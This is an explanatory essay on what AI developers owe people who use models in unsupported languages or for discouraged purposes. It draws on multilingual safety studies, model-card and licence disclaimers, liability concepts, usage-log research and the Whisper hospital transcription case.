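# Developer safety duties for languages and uses a model does not officially support

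## What "unsupported" means for a language or a use

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model's developer, the organisation that trains and releases it, often publishes a list of the languages it intends people to use (the supported languages) and the purposes it allows. Many people use models in other languages or for other purposes. An unsupported use is one in a language or for a purpose that the developer's documents exclude, discourage or do not mention. A disclaimer is any statement by which a developer limits what it supports or is responsible for. Whether a developer has a duty to protect people outside those limits is a question of law and ethics, but the answer also depends on how models behave in languages their developers did not prepare them for.

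Suppose a mother in northern Nigeria has a feverish child with malaria who can no longer drink. She asks a chatbot which medicine to give, writing in Hausa, a language with tens of millions of speakers. The chatbot runs on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer, Meta, lists eight supported languages: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. The chatbot replies in confident Hausa and recommends chloroquine. Nigeria's national guidance rules out chloroquine for falciparum malaria, and a child who cannot drink needs urgent medical care whatever the drug. The reply includes no warning that Hausa is not a supported language.

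The mother is invented, but her situation is likely. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* that parents increasingly turn to chatbots for child health information. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models twelve medical questions in English and in Hausa, including one about a child with malaria who cannot drink. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer down to −1 for a harmful one. Five small models that run on ordinary hardware, including Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. Llama sometimes replied in Swahili, which is unrelated to Hausa. The one frontier model in the study scored 1.75 in Hausa. The exact figures deserve little weight because the study had only 128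 answers, no clinician among the raters and poor agreement on which answers were harmful. But both raters found the same wide gap between the small models and the large one. So "unsupported" describes a developer's documents, and a reader cannot infer from it how well a given model will answer.

### How a model picks up a language nobody chose

A model becomes fluent in languages during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. It picks up whatever languages the collection contains. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, the company trained its largest model on 15.6 trillion tokens, or word fragments. A language-identification program sorted the web documents into 176 languages, and about 8% of the final mix, more than a trillion tokens, was multilingual.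 Meta chose that proportion by balancing scores on English and multilingual tests, so it intended the model to learn other languages, but it lists support for only a few of them.

The same thing happens when a developer wants only English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer, in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models* (2022), found considerable non-English text in supposedly English training collections. The more text a collection held in a language, the better models trained on it handled that language. They did not retrain models on text verified as purely English, so the evidence is correlational, though a causal link is plausible.

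Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, use the term "incidental multilingualism" for ability in many languages that arises as a side effect of gathering web text. They tested five models current in early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on tasks in 203 languages and explicitly allowed them to decline. On stories, language lessons, translation and coding, the models usually attempted more than 94% of the tasks but got far fewer right. Users of weakly covered languages therefore tend to get wrong answers and are seldom told about the model's limits.

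### Why safety may not follow

Chatbots learn to decline dangerous requests and notice emergencies mostly in post-training, the stage after pretraining, which uses much smaller datasets. In this stage, developers show the model example requests paired with the replies they want. Meta added Llama 3's safety measures during post-training and acknowledged in its report that safety knowledge in English did not readily carry over to other languages.

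Researchers only partly understand why safety training can fail to carry over from English to other languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that prompts in low-resource languages (those with little digital text to train or test on, however many people speak them) connect only weakly to the internal patterns that models associate with harm in English. This evidence is correlational. Some kinds of safety training also seem to transfer better than others. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which training against toxic language transferred across languages but training to refuse did not. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found that safety holds up across 60 languages in some recent open models but not in others, and that English results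 do not predict which.

Refusal is also the wrong thing to measure for the mother in the example, who has asked nothing improper and needs a correct answer, or at least encouragement to go to a clinic. Oladimeji and colleagues criticize most multilingual safety testing on these grounds, because a test that counts refusals cannot distinguish a sound answer from a confident mistake.

Many products add a filter, a separate program that screens what users type and what the model returns. Developers build filters for particular languages too. Microsoft has trained and tested its Content Safety filter in eight languages and warns that the quality "might vary" in others. Content Safety also powers the filter in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. NVIDIA's filter *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* supports nine languages.

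Referrals to human help depend on country as well as language. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude answered a plea for emotional support in six languages. Every version recommended professional help, but only the German one gave a crisis line number. *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs* (2025) compared several chatbots' replies to statements of suicidal intent and found that no chatbot supplied specific resources every time. One reply offered 988, the American crisis line, which would not help a Hausa speaker in Kano.

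### Five things "support" can mean

"Does the model support Hausa?" is therefore several questions at once. Mukherjee and colleagues already separate the languages a model lists when asked, those it can write and those it can work in reliably. For deciding what a developer owes, it helps to divide support by what somebody has actually done for the language:

- The training data contains it, by design or by accident.
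- Somebody has benchmarked the model's ability in it, which means running a standard test and recording the score.
- The developer has safety-trained the model in it, ideally with testers trying to provoke harmful answers.
- The filters around the model cover it.
- Users can reach help and make complaints in it: the referrals work where they live, and someone who reads the language handles their reports.

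A language can have training data and nothing else on this list, as is probably the case for Hausa in Llama 3.1 8B. Meta states that it trained the model on more languages than the eight it supports, and the Hausa output suggests that Hausa was one of them. There is little sign of the other items on the list. Yong and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 report gives adversarial safety test results for only eight languages, and neither Microsoft's filter list nor NVIDIA's includes Hausa.

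Official support does not guarantee the full set either. Thai is on Meta's list for Llama 3.1 and on NVIDIA's list, but it is not among the eight languages in which Microsoft trained and tested its filter. Microsoft offers Llama 3.1 in its model catalogue. A deployer (the organisation that builds a model into a product and offers it to users) could therefore combine the model with Microsoft's filter and serve Thai customers, even though the filter has not been tested in Thai. Only English, French, German and Spanish appear on all three lists.

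Asking a model which languages it supports does not produce a reliable answer. Mukherjee and colleagues asked each model in twenty phrasings, and Llama 4 Maverick's answers ranged from 1 to 183 languages. Meta's own figure for Llama 4 is 12. Mukherjee and colleagues also write that no major provider publishes an official list, but Meta's lists are a counterexample, though there may be few others. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) could not determine from Google's papers and websites which languages Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.0 officially support, so it assumed broad coverage.

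A language can be unsupported because the developer excludes it or because the developer never mentions it. A firm that reads "use in other languages is out of scope" has been warned, but one that finds no list may make the same assumption those researchers made. Short lists can also mislead. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* that Mistral claimed only a handful of languages for its models while multilingual users relied on them heavily. They think it more useful to ask how much dedicated effort each language received in development and testing. That seems right for judging a developer's conduct, since a developer controls its effort and can document it.

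### Unsupported purposes

Besides being in Hausa, the mother's question may have an unsupported purpose. Developers may limit purposes such as medical advice, therapy or use by children. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 puts prohibited purposes and unlisted languages under the same "out of scope" heading, but the two limits work differently.

A request in an unsupported language may be ordinary. A recipe in Hausa is no more dangerous than a recipe in English, but the developer has not prepared the model for requests in Hausa. A limit on use concerns the task or the person, and applies in English too. Some uses are prohibited because the user means harm, as with help in building a weapon. Others, like calculating a child's medicine dose, are legitimate and often urgent, but the developer worries that a mistake would be serious. A rule against use by minors depends on who is asking, which a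 model may be unable to tell from the text.

The two limits can make each other worse. A developer that discourages medical use will usually still rely on safeguards (anything that makes harmful output less likely) for people who ask medical questions anyway. The model might hedge, recognise a danger sign or send the user to a doctor, but it learned to do these things mainly in its well-covered languages. If someone asks in Hausa, the use is still risky and the safeguards may be missing. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, recommended toxic local products in Hausa as safe for people.

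How often the combination causes harm depends on the language and the model. Arabic has far more digital text than Hausa. *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice* reports that when three chatbots were asked about managing diabetes medicines during Ramadan, 13.8% of the Arabic answers and 8.0% of the English ones were harmful or contradicted guidelines. The overall effect of language on safety was just short of statistical significance.

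### How English-centred the research has been

A developer might reply that nobody could have known, and the research record partly supports this, though less each year. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly body for language technology. They searched abstracts for "safe" and "safety", discarded the 28% that were about something else, and recorded which languages each remaining paper studied.

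The review's yearly counts add up to 218 papers, of which 169 dealt with English alone. In 2024, 118 papers covered only English and 35 included other languages. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English, and smaller languages appeared mostly in large multilingual comparisons that provide little information about any one of them. Half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied. The review describes the gap as growing, which is true in absolute numbers, since English-only papers led by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. But the share of papers on other languages rose from one in seven to a little under a quarter, so this work roughly kept pace with a fast-growing field.

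Coverage is worse in the developers' own reports. Of 24 leading models with a published system report, 20 offered wide multilingual support, and 5 of the reports described multilingual safety training and adversarial testing. The review covers one family of venues and stops at 2024. Lemofouet and colleagues searched more widely in 2026 and kept 50 relevant studies on low-resource languages out of roughly 1,500 records. Safety tests were especially scarce for African languages. The research is sparse, but there is enough of it that a developer can no longer call the general problem unknown.

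Yong and colleagues ask developers to issue disclaimers for languages in which they have done no safety training, so that speakers know the risk. A company's lawyers may want the same disclaimer to protect the company from liability.

### What the law could make of a disclaimer

A duty of care is a legal or moral obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. A driver owes one to pedestrians she has never met and has no agreement with. To decide whether a duty exists, courts commonly ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen harm to someone in the injured person's position.

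Negligence is a failure to meet that duty. The injured person has to show that the duty existed, that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that the lapse caused the injury. A developer that took every reasonable precaution for Hausa speakers would not be negligent even if the child came to harm.

Where strict liability applies to products, the maker of a defective product is liable for the injuries the defect causes, however careful the maker was. The dispute is then about what counts as defective, which can depend on foreseeable misuse. Foreseeable misuse is use that a reasonable maker would expect to happen but that falls outside the intended purpose, meaning the use for which the maker says it designed the product.

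Disclaimers often appear in licences and terms of service, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The firm that built the mother's chatbot accepted Meta's licence, and she may have tapped "agree" on the firm's own terms, but her child agreed to nothing. Courts in many legal systems also refuse to enforce some exclusions of liability, especially for death and injury.

A disclaimer could remove a duty, narrow it, or only inform users. If it removes the duty, Meta owed the mother nothing from the day it published a list without Hausa on it. If it narrows the duty, Meta might not owe her accurate prescribing in Hausa but might still owe her something more basic, such as a reply that a child who cannot drink needs a clinic now. If it only informs users, Meta owes her whatever it would have owed without the list. The list then counts as one precaution, and its value depends on how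 likely she is to see it, understand it and have somewhere else to ask.

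## What developers' policies and model documents disclaim

Developers state their limits in several kinds of document. A model card, which the developer usually publishes beside the download, gives facts about a model, such as its training data, test scores and known weaknesses. A licence sets the terms on which people may use the model, and an acceptable use policy lists what they may not do with it. For a hosted product such as ChatGPT, the terms of service cover both. Developers also write guides for programmers who build on their models. Ordinary users may scroll past the terms of service when they open an account, and they will probably never open the other documents.

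### Meta's language clause, from Llama 2 to Muse

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 for use in English. The model card, which Microsoft's *Llama 2 7b* reproduces, put use in any other language out of scope. In the technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), Meta explained that it had tested the model only in English and trained it mostly on English data. *English at META*, by the translation-industry news site Slator, quotes Meta's warning that the model "may not be suitable for use in other languages".

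Readers could not easily tell whether "out of scope" meant forbidden or untested. In *Is it legal to use German language?*, a discussion on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, chewbacca89 wanted to use Llama 2 for a German business but could not work out whether Meta allowed it, because the model card put German out of scope and the licence did not mention languages. A copy of the card in Mintlify's *Model Details* has an extra sentence that permits developers to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) for other languages if they comply with the licence. Using the model in German without fine-tuning it is still out of scope, and it remains unclear whether that means forbidden.

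A year later, Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) was more specific, stating that Llama 3.1 "has not been optimized or safety tuned" for languages beyond the eight it supports. This is more useful than a warning that quality may drop, because it identifies a stage of work that Meta did not do. The guide also makes anyone who fine-tunes the model for another language responsible for using it safely in that language. Meta calls these people "developers", though most of them are deployers, so readers can mistake a clause about deployers' duties for one about Meta's own.

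In a passage of the same guide that bears directly on the mother's case, Meta warns that when a model writes in a language, "it may appear as if the language was supported" even if nobody has properly evaluated the model's safety in that language. Meta therefore knew when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 that fluent output could mislead people about support. It advised deployers to test extensively and suggested language filters to keep users away from unsupported languages.

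Llama 3.2 followed in September 2024 with the same eight supported languages. Its card, copied in Nous Research's *Llama-3.2-1B*, describes a model "meant to serve everyone" but puts every unlisted language out of scope. Meta expected deployers to run these small models on phones and other limited hardware, and recommended lighter safeguards for them. That is sensible engineering, but a cheap phone app in an unlisted language might then have both a weak model and a weak filter. The card does suggest that some unsupported languages were tested, because Meta's experts checked Llama 3 for child-safety risks in some of the additional languages in its training data, though the card does not name those languages.

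Meta raised the number of supported languages to twelve with Llama 4 in 2025. The model's card, as hosted in NVIDIA's *llama 4 scout 17b 16e instruct*, states that pretraining covered 200 languages, but it keeps unlisted languages out of scope and again makes developers responsible if they extend the model to them. Meta's launch post promoted the 200 languages as useful for fine-tuning. Meta therefore advertised all 200 languages while disclaiming support for most of them, and a deployer could easily see only the advertisement. The overview in Microsoft's *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E* lists multilingual text processing as a key capability. Further down, the page excludes languages not "referenced as supported in this model card" but doesn't list the supported ones, which appear on a separate page for the chat version, Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*.

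The documents for Muse, Meta's newest model family, contain less about languages than those for its earlier models. Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, is a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model that can run on a good home computer. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* reports training data in more than 100 languages. Meta has not evaluated the model in all of them and warns that performance may degrade outside "the strongly supported set", but the card doesn't list the languages in that set or break down safety results by language. The card also no longer lists unlisted languages as out of scope. Instead, Meta writes that developers "should perform their own safety testing" for the languages they propose to use. NVIDIA also offers the model and lists its deployment geography as "Global" in its own document, *Muse Glimmer*.

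In October 2026 Meta released the weights of a far larger model. Its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), mentions additional safety training and "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", and refers readers to a model card for detailed results. Neither the announcement nor *Muse Spark 1.3*, Meta's product page for a hosted model in the family, mentions human languages.

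This is a step backwards for anyone trying to find out whether their language is supported. Hausa speakers could at least see from the Llama 4 list that theirs was not. Muse Glimmer may well be better at Hausa than Llama 3.1 8B was, but a deployer would have to test it to find out.

### Scores, exclusions and filter lists from other developers

Anthropic publishes much more about ability. Its *Multilingual support* reports how models score in 14 languages on Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 42 languages, as a percentage of each model's English score. The strongest model in the table, Claude Fable 5.2, reaches 98.5% of its English score in Yoruba, which is spoken mainly in Nigeria and Benin. The smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, reaches 87.0%. If Haiku answered 80 of 100 questions correctly in English, it would answer about 70 correctly in Yoruba. Global-MMLU includes Hausa,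 but Anthropic's table does not.

These are strong results for a language with little digital text. They come from the models' highest effort setting, so a deployment at a lower setting might do worse. They measure exam knowledge, and the page has no figures on whether Claude recognises emergencies or refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Yoruba as in English. Anthropic describes Claude as capable in many languages not in the table and advises customers to test the ones they need.

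Comparing this page with Meta's cards shows that "supported" is a poor guide to ability, since a language that one company supports can be weaker than a language that another company doesn't list as supported. Thai is an official language of Llama 3.1, yet in the scores that Nous Research reproduces, the 8B model got 50.3% on a Thai version of the exam, about 72% of its English score of 69.4%. Haiku did better in Yoruba relative to its English score, although Anthropic describes Yoruba only as benchmarked. The comparison is rough because the tests and model generations differ.

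In the model card for Phi-4, a small open-weight model from December 2024, Microsoft warns that performance is worse outside English and states that the model is not intended for multilingual use. About 8% of the training data was nevertheless multilingual, the same share as in Llama 3. Microsoft released Phi-4 under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use, so the statement in the model card does not prohibit multilingual use.

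Filters such as Microsoft's Content Safety have their own language lists, and Microsoft advises deployers to test its filter for each application. The content filters in Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting models, long covered English, French and Spanish. In June 2025 Amazon added a "Standard" tier for more than 60 languages and kept the older filters as "Classic". Whether a deployer's filter covers Indonesian, for example, may therefore depend on a configuration setting that users cannot see.

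### Limits on medical advice, self-harm and age

The 2025 general terms of OpenAI and Google limit the purposes their models can be used for, but not the languages. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. They also prohibit promoting or facilitating suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's terms of use require users to be at least 13 and those under 18 to have a parent's permission.

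Google has different rules for programmers and for the public. Its terms for the Gemini API, which programmers use to build on its models, forbid using the service in clinical practice or to provide medical advice. They also forbid building it into products aimed at under-18s or likely to attract them. In its general terms for generative AI, Google tells users not to rely on the service for medical or mental health advice.

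Clauses of this kind affect businesses and people seeking help differently. The self-harm rule lets a company act against a customer who builds something that encourages suicide. A suicidal person who asks for help has broken no rule, and the rule does nothing to ensure a good reply. Similarly, the medical clauses apply to a firm that sells automated diagnosis, but they don't ensure a useful answer for a parent with a sick child, who mostly wants to know what to do next.

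Developers that set age limits often assign the checking to someone else. Meta does not intend Muse Glimmer for anyone under 18, but the model runs offline on a home computer. Meta makes the deployer responsible for assessing and reducing the risks where a product might reach minors. OpenAI has more options because it runs ChatGPT itself. In September 2025 it announced that it was building a system to estimate users' ages and give a more restricted version to those classified as under 18.

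### Five kinds of clause

Most of these clauses fall into five kinds, and each reaches different people.

| Kind | Example | Whom it addresses | Would an end user see it, and in which language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | The Muse Spark 1.3 page, on languages | Nobody | There is nothing to see |
| Claim of ability without a claim of safety | The exam scores from Anthropic | Programmers choosing a model | Rarely, though advertising may repeat it; mostly English |
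| Advice to test | The Muse Glimmer card from Meta | Deployers | Almost never; usually English |
| Contractual exclusion | The medical clauses of OpenAI and Google | Customers and account holders | Possibly at sign-up, in a language the company has translated its terms into |
| Technical block | The language filter that Meta suggested for Llama 3.1 | Whoever is typing | Yes, as a refusal in whatever language the deployer chose |

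One document can combine claims, advice and omissions. The Muse Glimmer card claims ability in 100 languages and advises testing, but does not list the languages Meta tested. Some clauses are hard to classify. The language limits for Llama 2 and Phi-4 exclude uses, but they appear in model cards, and a model card probably does not bind anyone unless the licence makes it part of the agreement.

A licence can limit a developer's liability without mentioning languages. In the Llama 2 licence, Meta (2023) makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether the model is appropriate for their purpose. Meta also rules out liability for lost profits and indirect damages under any legal theory, including negligence and product liability. Muse Glimmer is under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with nearly the same sentence about appropriateness. Product liability law determines how far a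 court would enforce such terms.

In the example from Nigeria, Meta's list, advice and licence all went to the firm that built the chatbot. Unless the firm passed the warning on, the mother had no practical way of learning about it. To find and understand the model card, she would need to know which model the chatbot ran on and be able to read English. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that Meta's terms require products built on Llama to display the words "Built with Llama", but an "about" page is enough, and the label includes nothing about languages.

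Occasionally a third party tells users that their language is not officially supported. *What Meta builds*, an overview of Meta's models on the Iranian site RGB.ir, points out that Persian is not among Llama 4's twelve supported languages and calls this the most important sentence on the page for its readers. The site is obscure, and a speaker of an unlisted language would come across it only when researching models.

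Only a technical block works regardless of what the user reads. Blocking Hausa would have kept the mother from getting a harmful answer, but it would also have stopped every harmless question in the language. The high attempt rates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured suggest that developers seldom block languages. Whether they should do so depends on which safeguards people are owed.

### How the documents compare with the models' answers

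A developer could also put its disclaimer in the answer itself, where the user would see it, and in the user's own language. Chatbots used to include disclaimers fairly often when answering medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, put 500 medical questions to successive generations of language models and searched the answers for phrases warning that the model was no substitute for a professional. The share of answers with such a warning fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. They also gave 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs to models that can read images, and the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

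Companies kept their medical disclaimers in the terms while those disclaimers were disappearing from the models' answers, so a developer that relies on having warned people would have to rely on terms that users rarely read. An answer without a disclaimer can still be right. The models improved a great deal over those years, and a reader who sees the same warning under every answer may stop noticing it. A search for disclaimer phrases can also miss an answer that tells someone to go to hospital, which would help a feverish child far more than a stock sentence about not being a doctor.

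In the United States, software that helps make clinical decisions can count as a medical device, which needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had not authorised any large language model for this purpose when Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3 in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. They gave the models a range of clinical scenarios, with instructions based on the FDA's criteria for software that does not count as a device. Both models readily produced the kind of specific, directive advice that a regulated device would give, particularly in emergencies.

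The study tested whether two models, both now old, could be induced to behave this way, so it does not show how often patients receive such advice. It does show that a model can serve purposes outside those its documents describe. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 3 prohibits the unlicensed practice of medicine, but Llama 3 gave the advice anyway. The policy has no effect on the output unless the developer also trains the model to follow it or a deployer adds a filter.

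OpenAI publicly confirmed a similar separation between its policy and its model's behaviour. After it revised the policy in October 2025, some news reports and social media posts claimed that ChatGPT would no longer give medical advice. Karan Singhal, who led the company's health work, replied that this was untrue and that the model's behaviour had not changed. His reply is better evidence than the policy of what OpenAI expected people to do with ChatGPT.

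### Why developers disclaim

Some of these clauses accurately describe a model's limits. Meta had tested Llama 2 in English, so a claim to support German would have been false. The Llama 3.1 statement about missing safety training is the kind of disclosure Yong and colleagues ask for, and deployers can act on it. If courts or regulators treated every such admission as proof of fault, developers would have a reason to disclose less. Meta's documents have become vaguer since Llama 4, though they contain no explanation for the change.

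Developers also reasonably point out that nobody can test a general-purpose model for every use in every language. Meta acknowledges this in the Llama 3.2 model card, according to Nous Research's copy. A clinic in Kano knows things Meta does not, such as the local drugs, the referral routes and its patients' dialect. Permission to fine-tune lets that clinic build something better than Meta would, which a strict ban on unlisted languages would prevent.

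This argument is strongest when a competent deployer has read the documents. It is weaker for a phone app whose maker never opened the model card, and weaker still for someone who downloads a model and talks to it directly, with no deployer to do the testing. It also leaves the developer poorly informed, because once people download a Llama model, Meta cannot see what they type or what the model answers unless they choose to share it. Meta could warn in 2024 that unsupported languages might look supported, but it cannot tell from its own records how many people were misled.

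## Finding out who uses a model outside its stated limits

A developer's duty to people who use its model outside its stated limits depends partly on whether it knew about them or should have known. Courts ask a similar question about foreseeable misuse in product liability cases. Developers that host their own chatbots have the best evidence of such use, because every conversation passes through their computers. They can run programs over the logs to label each conversation by language and topic. Since 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have published studies of this kind, which describe heavy use for purposes that the companies discourage or did not design for.

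### What the developers' own studies found

Over half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have gained share fastest since July 2023. English also accounted for a minority of conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, about 45%, in a worldwide sample from January 2026 used in *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026).

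OpenAI assigns each user a single language, the one they use in the most messages. A woman who writes 60 messages in English for work and 40 in Hausa about her children therefore counts as an English user, and the figures don't show her use of Hausa.

Health is one of the most common topics. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide concern healthcare and that one in four of its 800 million regular users, about 200 million people, asks about it every week. Microsoft's *It's About Time* analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations and found that health was the most common topic on phones in every month and at every time of day. Costa-Gomes and colleagues later looked at over 500,000 health conversations, and nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or a condition. One in seven of those was about somebody else, such as a child or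 a parent, so the mother with the feverish child is in a common position. These figures are worldwide totals and do not show how many of the questions were in Hausa or Burmese.

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) used a narrower definition and counted only conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do. About 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations qualified, and 27% of those were about health and wellness. The questions included medication doses and infant care, although Anthropic states that Claude is not designed to provide medical guidance. Some people told Claude that they were asking it because they could not reach or afford a professional, so Anthropic now knows that it has such users. Advice to see a doctor does little to help them.

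Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that emotional support, including coaching, counselling and relationship advice, accounts for a smaller share, 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations. Anthropic had not designed Claude for this either. After the study, it began working with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on how Claude should respond to struggling users.

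The studies are weakest on children. Anthropic describes its results as adult usage because Claude.ai is open only to adults, but this assumes that no minors broke the rule. OpenAI leaves under-18s out of its adoption figures, and the age charts in its *Signals individual data* (2026) rely on self-reported ages. The best available figure is second-hand. SeoProfy, a marketing firm, cites a Pew Research finding that 57% of Americans aged 13 to 17 have used chatbots to search for information. That figure covers all chatbots, and much of the use may be within the rules, since ChatGPT accepts 13-year-olds with a parent's permission. If OpenAI's system for estimating ages works, the company will have better evidence about minors than any survey could provide.

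### What summaries, surveys and complaints miss

Users have good reason not to want a company's staff reading their conversations, so developers increasingly study summaries instead. Costa-Gomes and colleagues explain that at Microsoft, one program removes names, phone numbers and similar details, and a language model then writes a short English summary of each conversation. All later analysis uses the summaries, and no researcher sees the original text.

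This protects privacy but hides the failures that matter most here. If the mother had asked Copilot, the summary might have read "parent asks about malaria medicine for a child". An analyst would correctly count a health question without learning that the drug was wrong or that the reply had drifted into Swahili. If the summarising model misinterpreted the Hausa, even the topic might be wrong. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not observe what people did after reading the answers.

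Outsiders can read about a million real conversations in each of two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat offered people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from websites where visitors tried out many models, including open-weight ones. Most of the people who found these sites were probably enthusiasts, and the conversations date from 2023 and 2024. An auditor can use the collections to show that people ask medical questions in a particular language, but not to estimate how many do.

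App store download counts show which country users are in, but that is a poor guide to their language. A user in Nigeria might write to a chatbot in English, Hausa, Yoruba or a mixture. Surveys can reach people whom the logs miss, such as children and people who run a model on their own computers. But surveys depend on honest answers, and one offered only in English would leave out many of these users. They also tend to cover AI in general rather than a specific model. For example, OpenAI's healthcare report cites the company's own survey, in which three in five American adults said they had used AI tools for health in the previous three months, but the figure is not specific to ChatGPT.

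Support tickets are few but detailed. If somebody at the company can read the language, the developer can learn from a ticket what the user asked, what the model answered and why the answer was harmful. But people complain only after they notice a problem, and the mother had no reason to complain because she had received a confident answer in her own language.

### Why small languages go missing from the count

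Developers identify languages automatically, usually with a program that compares short sequences of letters in a text with those common in each language. This works well on a page of formal prose, but chat messages are often only a few words long. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) discarded every line under ten characters from their test data because identifying the language of such short lines was not a meaningful task. That limit would exclude a message containing only "zazzabi", the seven-letter Hausa word for fever.

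Ortiz Suarez and colleagues asked speakers of 109 languages to label text from the web, then tested eight popular language identification programs on it. They concluded that earlier tests had overestimated accuracy for many languages. For smaller languages, the programs learn mostly from religious texts, which do not much resemble the messages people send to a model. The researchers also used a simple program to remove stray English lines from their data, but had to exempt Shona, Southern Sotho and Nigerian Pidgin because it mistook too many lines in those languages for English. A developer that made the same mistake with its logs would count people writing in these languages as English speakers.

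Many people also write their language in the Latin alphabet even though it has its own script. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on Indian languages in which the best programs identified the language with almost 99% accuracy in native scripts but only about 80% in romanised text. Hindi and Urdu, for example, are easy to tell apart in their own scripts, but in Latin letters they share many words and spellings. Benton and colleagues cut the error rate on romanised text from about one sentence in five to fewer than one in twelve by training on artificially varied spellings. Romanised text is still much harder to identify than native script.

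Romanised words usually have no standard spelling. Sapkota, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LipiMix*, collected Nepali comments from YouTube and Facebook and matched more than 92,000 spellings to about 15,600 words, or roughly six spellings per word. The commenters also mixed Nepali with English in the same sentence. *IndicTriMix* (2026), which covers text that mixes three languages, lists slang and abbreviations as further difficulties. A program that must assign each message a single language will often label such mixed text as English.

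Errors can also inflate the count for a small language. Suppose 1,000 of a million messages are in Hausa, and the program wrongly labels one in every thousand of the others as Hausa. About half of the messages labelled Hausa will then be in other languages. An analyst who sees this will probably set the program to apply the label only at very high confidence, which removes the mislabelled messages but also many real Hausa ones, especially short or mixed ones. Benton and colleagues describe how the same filtering keeps romanised text out of web collections, leaving little of it to train the next generation of identification programs.

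A developer can measure how often its program misidentifies the language of messages by paying a few speakers to check a sample whose writers have agreed to share them. If the program hasn't been checked this way, a low count of messages in a language is weak evidence that nobody uses the model in that language.

### Open-weight models and the Whisper case

Meta has no logs from downloaded copies of Llama, so it cannot count their users by language or age. Even the total number of users is unknown, because a firm can download a model once and serve millions of people with it.

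Some evidence is public, however. People publish fine-tuned versions on Hugging Face, often labelled by language, and ask about unsupported uses in forums, as the user with the German business did. A developer could search for published Hausa versions of its model, but it would miss an app whose maker published nothing.

Anyone can download Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, though OpenAI advised against using it in "high-risk domains". Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in an Associated Press investigation, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a note-taking tool based on Whisper. Its maker, Nabla, estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million medical visits.

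Whisper sometimes produces text that nobody spoke. Burke and Schellmann cite a study that found 187 cases in just over 13,000 clear audio clips, about 1.4%. One transcript included a nonexistent medicine called "hyperactivated antibiotics". Nabla's tool deleted the original recordings for what the company called data safety reasons, so if a clinician missed a made-up sentence, nobody could later check it against the audio.

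OpenAI had a download count for one version of Whisper, which people had downloaded over 4.2 million times in a month. OpenAI could not tell from that number that hospitals were among the users, but it might have found out through a web search. Nabla's *How we built the best speech to text engine for medical encounters* explained that the company was adapting Whisper for medicine, and its comparison of rival products used versions from January 2023. OpenAI could also have asked its business partners Microsoft and Oracle, which offered Whisper through their cloud services, about medical customers.

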